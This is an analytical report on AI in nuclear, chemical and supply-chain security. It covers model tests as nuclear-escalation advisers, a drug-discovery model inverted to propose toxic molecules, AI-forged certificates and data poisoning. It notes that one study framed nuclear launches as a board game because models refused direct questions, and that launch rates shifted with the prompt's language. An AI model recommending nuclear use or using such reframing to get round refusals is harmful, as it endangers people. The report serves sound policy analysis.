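Two papers from August 2026 tested models as advisers, which is closer to how officials might use them. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation. They had eight models recommend an action from a fixed list and asked each question five times.

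The models were much more restrained than Payne's. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of escalation answers, depending on the model, and actual use in under 2 percent. But a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of escalation questions, and for 24 percent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The advice also varied by country. The average rate of nuclear recommendations was 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some such differences could reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

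*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models with a single decision at the end of a fictional crisis. Only the side the models advised had nuclear weapons, and launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes.

The language of the prompt had a large effect on some models. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate fell from 53 percent in English to 13 percent in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Five other models, including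 GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached the tactical-use level in every deadline game in Payne's study and launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs, yet it recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. The studies measured different things, but a gap this large suggests that the design of the test matters at least as much as the model. None of these figures is a good estimate of what a model would advise in a real crisis.

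### What the simulations mean for NC3

Payne's study didn't test AI inside NC3, so it has little bearing on Cox and Williams's proposal for early warning. His models had no radar or satellite data to interpret, no officer to advise and no connection to real weapons. The proposal would need software that interprets sensor data, and testing it would mean measuring how often that software misses attacks or raises false alarms, and whether officers can tell when it is wrong.

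The results matter more for language models that advise on escalation. Together with the two follow-ups, they show that a model's advice can change with the scenario, the country or the language, or when a question is repeated. Officials could discover this in peacetime by asking the same question many times in different ways, so Peters's proposal is reasonable for planning and war games. In a crisis, they might have time to ask only once, and under a deadline, which is when GPT-5.2 became most aggressive.

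None of the three studies measured whether such advice changes what people decide. Jensen and colleagues recommend research on how humans and models work together, which would test the human-in-the-loop commitment more directly. Until that research is done, governments could strengthen the commitment by guaranteeing that the person deciding has, as Petrov did, at least one source of warning that AI hasn't filtered.

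## Misuse of AI in chemical weapons design and the nuclear supply chain

Most of the centre's work on AI is about how governments might use it. Two more recent studies cover how others might misuse it to design chemical weapons or sell fake parts to nuclear power plants. CSSS contributed to both, but an American company did the modelling for the chemical study and a Vienna think tank published the nuclear one.

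### A drug-design program turned around

In 2020 the organisers of a conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to give a talk on how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The conference meets every two years to discuss how new research might affect chemical and biological weapons. The company had never considered how its work could be misused, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Sean Ekins, its chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to attempt such misuse themselves to see what was possible.

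Software of this kind normally avoids molecules it predicts will be toxic, but the researchers made it favour them. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it proposed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. These included a notorious nerve agent, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some predicted to be more toxic than the nerve agent.

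Filippa Lentzos, then co-director of CSSS, helped write up the experiment for the journal Nature Machine Intelligence in 2022. She thought it could be "a useful springboard for policy development", and the team briefed the White House science office on it. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and did nothing further to narrow down the list. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat.

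### What the experiment left out

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the figure of 40,000 is a count of predictions. The team also didn't check whether a chemist could make them. The university's announcement called the molecules "highly toxic", which is true of the known chemical weapons among them but unproven for the rest.

The software's rediscovery of known weapons is the best evidence that its scores are meaningful, because the team hadn't given it the exact structure of the nerve agent. Rediscovering a known weapon adds no new capability, so the new molecules would matter more. But the predictions about them are harder to trust, because such software tends to be less reliable for molecules unlike those it learned from.

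Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, objected that past weapons programmes had often failed to turn theory into practice. A weapons maker would still have to obtain ingredients, produce the substance safely, keep it from degrading and find a way to deliver it. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work.

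Both views can be right, depending on who is trying to make a weapon. A longer list of molecules would help terrorists little, because they have had designs available since chemists worked out the known nerve agents decades ago. A government with skilled chemists and its own laboratories might gain more, particularly if it wanted a substance that inspectors weren't looking for.

According to King's College London, Lentzos and her co-authors proposed that scientific conferences discuss the problem and that funding applications include statements on a project's wider effects. Universities would teach science and computing students about misuse, and a hotline would let people report anyone designing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. Companies would keep their models on their own computers and let outsiders use them only through a controlled interface. Ekins added that such an interface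 could limit who used a model and how many molecules they could request. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation would be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily lead to weapons.

Most of these measures are inexpensive enough to justify on weak evidence. The controlled interface is probably the least effective, since anyone refused access could use similar open-source software. The authors also warned that companies which make chemicals to order face few checks. If production is the main barrier, those companies are the obvious place for stricter rules, but none of the proposals deals with them directly.

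### How later assessments judge the risk

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, set up a working group on AI. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group concludes that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It pays particular attention to automated laboratories, where machines carry out experiments that a user may order remotely. These laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but commercial versions are spreading.

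Automation could weaken the barrier that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described. Much of a chemist's skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. The working group expects automated laboratories to reduce the need for this knowledge, which could also change the signs that inspectors look for. It recommends that the OPCW track the technology, run exercises on real uses and share indicators of misuse with governments.

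General-purpose AI systems could help with the laboratory work left out of the 2022 experiment, which used a specialised tool to find molecules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries. According to Inside Privacy, the report finds that these systems can write laboratory instructions and help users fix failed procedures, but that their effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain because of the practical barriers to making chemical weapons.

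According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading AI developers and the British and American government testing institutes treat a major AI-enabled chemical attack as credible. On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, warned that rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical weapons (EconoTimes, *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*). Arnold and Mauroni (2026) are more sceptical about unconventional weapons in general, and argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that nightmare scenarios have hijacked policy.

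The risk deserves more attention than it did in 2022, mainly because AI can now help beyond the design stage. The size of the risk is still unclear. Testing how much AI helps people with comparable but harmless laboratory tasks would measure it better than counting molecules.

### How counterfeit parts reach nuclear plants

Counterfeiters in the nuclear industry usually want money, but their products can kill. *Counterfeiting, Artificial Intelligence, and Supply Chains in the Nuclear Sector* (Hobbs and Naser, 2025) reports that counterfeit steel pipes carrying steam burst at a nuclear plant in China in 2006, killing two workers. By 2025 Christopher Hobbs, a former co-director of CSSS, was running another King's group, the King's Institute for Applied Security Studies. Zoha Naser worked for both groups.

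A fake can enter the supply chain at several points. A manufacturer may certify steel pipe that never had the heat treatment needed to stop it cracking. A trader may relabel a cheap part and sell it for more, perhaps after moving it through a loosely regulated free trade zone to hide its origin. Some buyers knowingly order from illegitimate firms. Plants struggle to spot any of this because they deal mainly with their immediate suppliers. In a 2021 McKinsey study that Hobbs and Naser cite, only 2 percent of companies could map their supply chains beyond their suppliers' suppliers.

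It is unclear how common counterfeit parts are in the nuclear supply chain. A US government study in 1990 found that more than 60 percent of the country's operating nuclear plants had, or suspected they had, counterfeit or non-conforming parts. Non-conforming parts can include honestly made ones that fail to meet a specification. In Hobbs and Naser's 2024 survey, over 40 percent of respondents from the nuclear industry had experienced attempts to bring counterfeits into their organisations. Hobbs and Naser don't give the number of respondents, so the figure is only a rough guide.

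The centre had published a handbook on the subject the year before, *Securing the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Hobbs, Naser and colleagues, 2024). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes nuclear safety and inspects nuclear programmes, paid for it. The handbook distinguishes counterfeit items, which imitate a genuine product, from fraudulent ones, which a seller misrepresents. One example of fraud is safety equipment with illegitimate quality certificates, which may look sound until a plant has to rely on it in an emergency.

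Most publicly known cases concern safety, so Hobbs and colleagues had to infer what similar failures might mean for security. Deliberate sabotage through a supply chain is possible, as the exploding pagers and walkie-talkies in Lebanon in 2024 showed. But stopping an intelligence service from hiding explosives requires different countermeasures from stopping a forger who is trying to save money on steel.

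### Forgers and inspectors with similar tools

AI is more likely to help with fraud than with physical imitation, since it can produce convincing paperwork for substandard steel but can't strengthen the steel itself. Hobbs and Naser warn that forgers could use it to make up test results, write certificates or invent staff for a company that barely exists. AOG Technics, a firm that sold fraudulent aircraft parts to major airlines until it was exposed in 2023, had fake LinkedIn profiles for several executives. There is no sign that the firm used AI, but AI would have made those profiles easier to produce.

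The nuclear cases in the paper are also warnings by analogy. People falsified quality certificates in South Korea between 2012 and 2014, and others falsified quality data at the Creusot Forge in France and at a fuel plant at Sellafield in Britain. Hobbs and Naser state that none of these cases involved AI. VCDNP's *Expert Papers*, the publisher's summary, misleadingly describes the paper's examples of fake parts, software and documents as "all enhanced with the help of AI".

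If forgers managed without AI, its main effect may be to make fraud cheaper and more common. A buyer could still catch a false certificate, however genuine it looked, by contacting the laboratory named on it. That check would fail if a manufacturer had falsified its own records, so the buyer would need to test the part.

AI could also help forgers learn what to fake. In 2023 Samsung employees leaked source code and internal meeting documents by entering them into ChatGPT. If nuclear staff entered a list of obsolete parts they couldn't find, a counterfeiter who obtained the list would know which parts to offer them.

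Inspectors have useful tools too. Altana, an American company, combines customs declarations, shipping records and order descriptions to map a firm's suppliers several tiers back. Exiger, which does similar work, already has clients in the US nuclear sector. Cybord, an Israeli company, inspects electronic components during assembly, comparing images and other measurements with records of known parts. Its software reads the maker's markings and checks for signs of age or damage, such as corrosion and cracks.

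Each tool depends on the quality of its data. Supplier maps rely partly on documents that a dishonest trader may have written. Image checks should work best on mass-produced electronics, for which there are many examples, and less well on specialised reactor parts that factories rarely make. An attacker might also tamper with a model's training data so that the model approves a bad supplier. Hobbs and Naser cite research suggesting that corrupting 0.1 percent of the data can significantly alter a model's decisions.

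The nuclear industry has made limited use of AI in its supply chains. One reason may be that regulators want clear evidence for safety decisions, and many AI models can't show how they reached a conclusion. Hobbs and Naser recommend introducing the tools gradually, with people still reviewing decisions about suppliers and critical parts. They also worry that inspectors who rely on AI will lose the ability to spot fakes by eye. Their advice is sensible, but they don't measure whether any of these tools catches more nuclear counterfeits than existing inspections do.

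### Project Alpha and the export of know-how

Weapons programmes, by contrast, often seek genuine goods and expertise from honest suppliers. Project Alpha, a team within CSSS, began work in 2011 with British government funding, according to Bowen's *The Private Sector as a Non-Proliferation Asset*. It aimed to help British firms recognise and resist such buyers. It also studied smuggling networks and held events for companies in China (King's College London, *Ian J. Stewart, featured in October WorldECR journal*, 2014), and later wrote guidance for universities. The project ended in early 2020, when Ian Stewart, who ran it, moved to an American research centre (*Project Alpha*, 2022).

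Much of the Centre's research concerned exports that never pass through a port, such as designs sent by email. Export controls cover information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item, so emailing a design abroad may require a licence. Customs officers can't detect these emails, so in practice the authorities depend on the sender to realise that a licence is needed and apply for one.

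In 2011 Norway's Institute for Energy Technology agreed to test nuclear fuel for the Brazilian navy's nuclear programme. The institute made the sample to Brazilian specifications and reportedly sent back the results electronically. It had no export licence, and Norwegian police opened an investigation. In its 2016 case studies, King's College London argues that a licence application would have let the government see the transfer and block it or set conditions. Norway would also have passed the details to the IAEA, which could have compared them with Brazil's own declarations.

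Cloud storage can make it unclear where an export takes place, since a company may not know which country holds its files. The law firm Fieldfisher explains that, under British guidance, an exporter with suitable safeguards, such as end-to-end encryption, needs a licence only for the country where the intended recipient is. The owner of the data remains responsible for it even if a cloud company manages it, and has to judge which safeguards are good enough.

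Information already in the public domain and basic scientific research are also exempt. In *Examining intangible controls*, Stewart (2016) found that governments and universities interpreted the research exemption inconsistently because its definition was vague. He suggested tying the exemption to technology readiness levels, a scale developed by NASA that runs from basic principles at level 1 to a system proven in use at level 9. The exemption might end at level 4 or 5 for most controlled technology and at level 3, experimental proof of concept, for nuclear weapons and other technology with no civilian use.

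This would give researchers a clearer rule, but it would miss some early work. The molecules from the 2022 experiment had no laboratory proof, so they would probably fall below even the stricter threshold. Stewart also acknowledged that scientists would have to know which use to measure readiness against. The same material might be ready for a bicycle frame but years away from use in a missile.

Stewart thought written information was seldom enough on its own. Chinese firms had bought equipment, hired consultants and acquired foreign companies in order to make carbon fibre, but by 2016 they still couldn't produce the better grades in large quantities. Even 3D printing required an operator who knew how to adjust the design and the machine. He therefore wanted governments to concentrate on the most dangerous information, such as nuclear weapon designs, and to control training and technical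 help as well. For companies holding sensitive files, he proposed security standards like those that protect credit card data.

### Machine learning in safeguards and controls on AI

Stewart's distinction between written information and practical skill is harder to apply to current AI. A model is a set of files that someone can copy like a blueprint, but it can also answer questions and help a user correct mistakes, as a consultant would. Export rules treat consulting as technical assistance, and some countries control it only when the exporter knows of a link to weapons of mass destruction. The company behind a general-purpose model may not know what a particular user is building.

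CSSS appears to have published little on this problem. After Project Alpha closed, the centre released a catalogue of fourteen cases about technology leaving universities and research institutes, according to King's College London's *New research examines safer knowledge transfer in research settings* (2020). King's College London's *Strategic Trade Controls* describes further work on foreign investment, Brexit and the training of officials, but doesn't mention AI.

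Machine learning also has a small place in the centre's work on safeguards, the checks by which the IAEA verifies that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Williams and her co-authors suggested that AI could help monitor compliance with treaties, but they didn't develop a system to do it. The OPCW's working group has gone further for chemical weapons, proposing software that would digitise governments' declarations, extract the data and flag inconsistencies for experts to examine. The OPCW could test the software on old declarations whose errors its staff have already found, to see how many it misses before inspectors rely on it.
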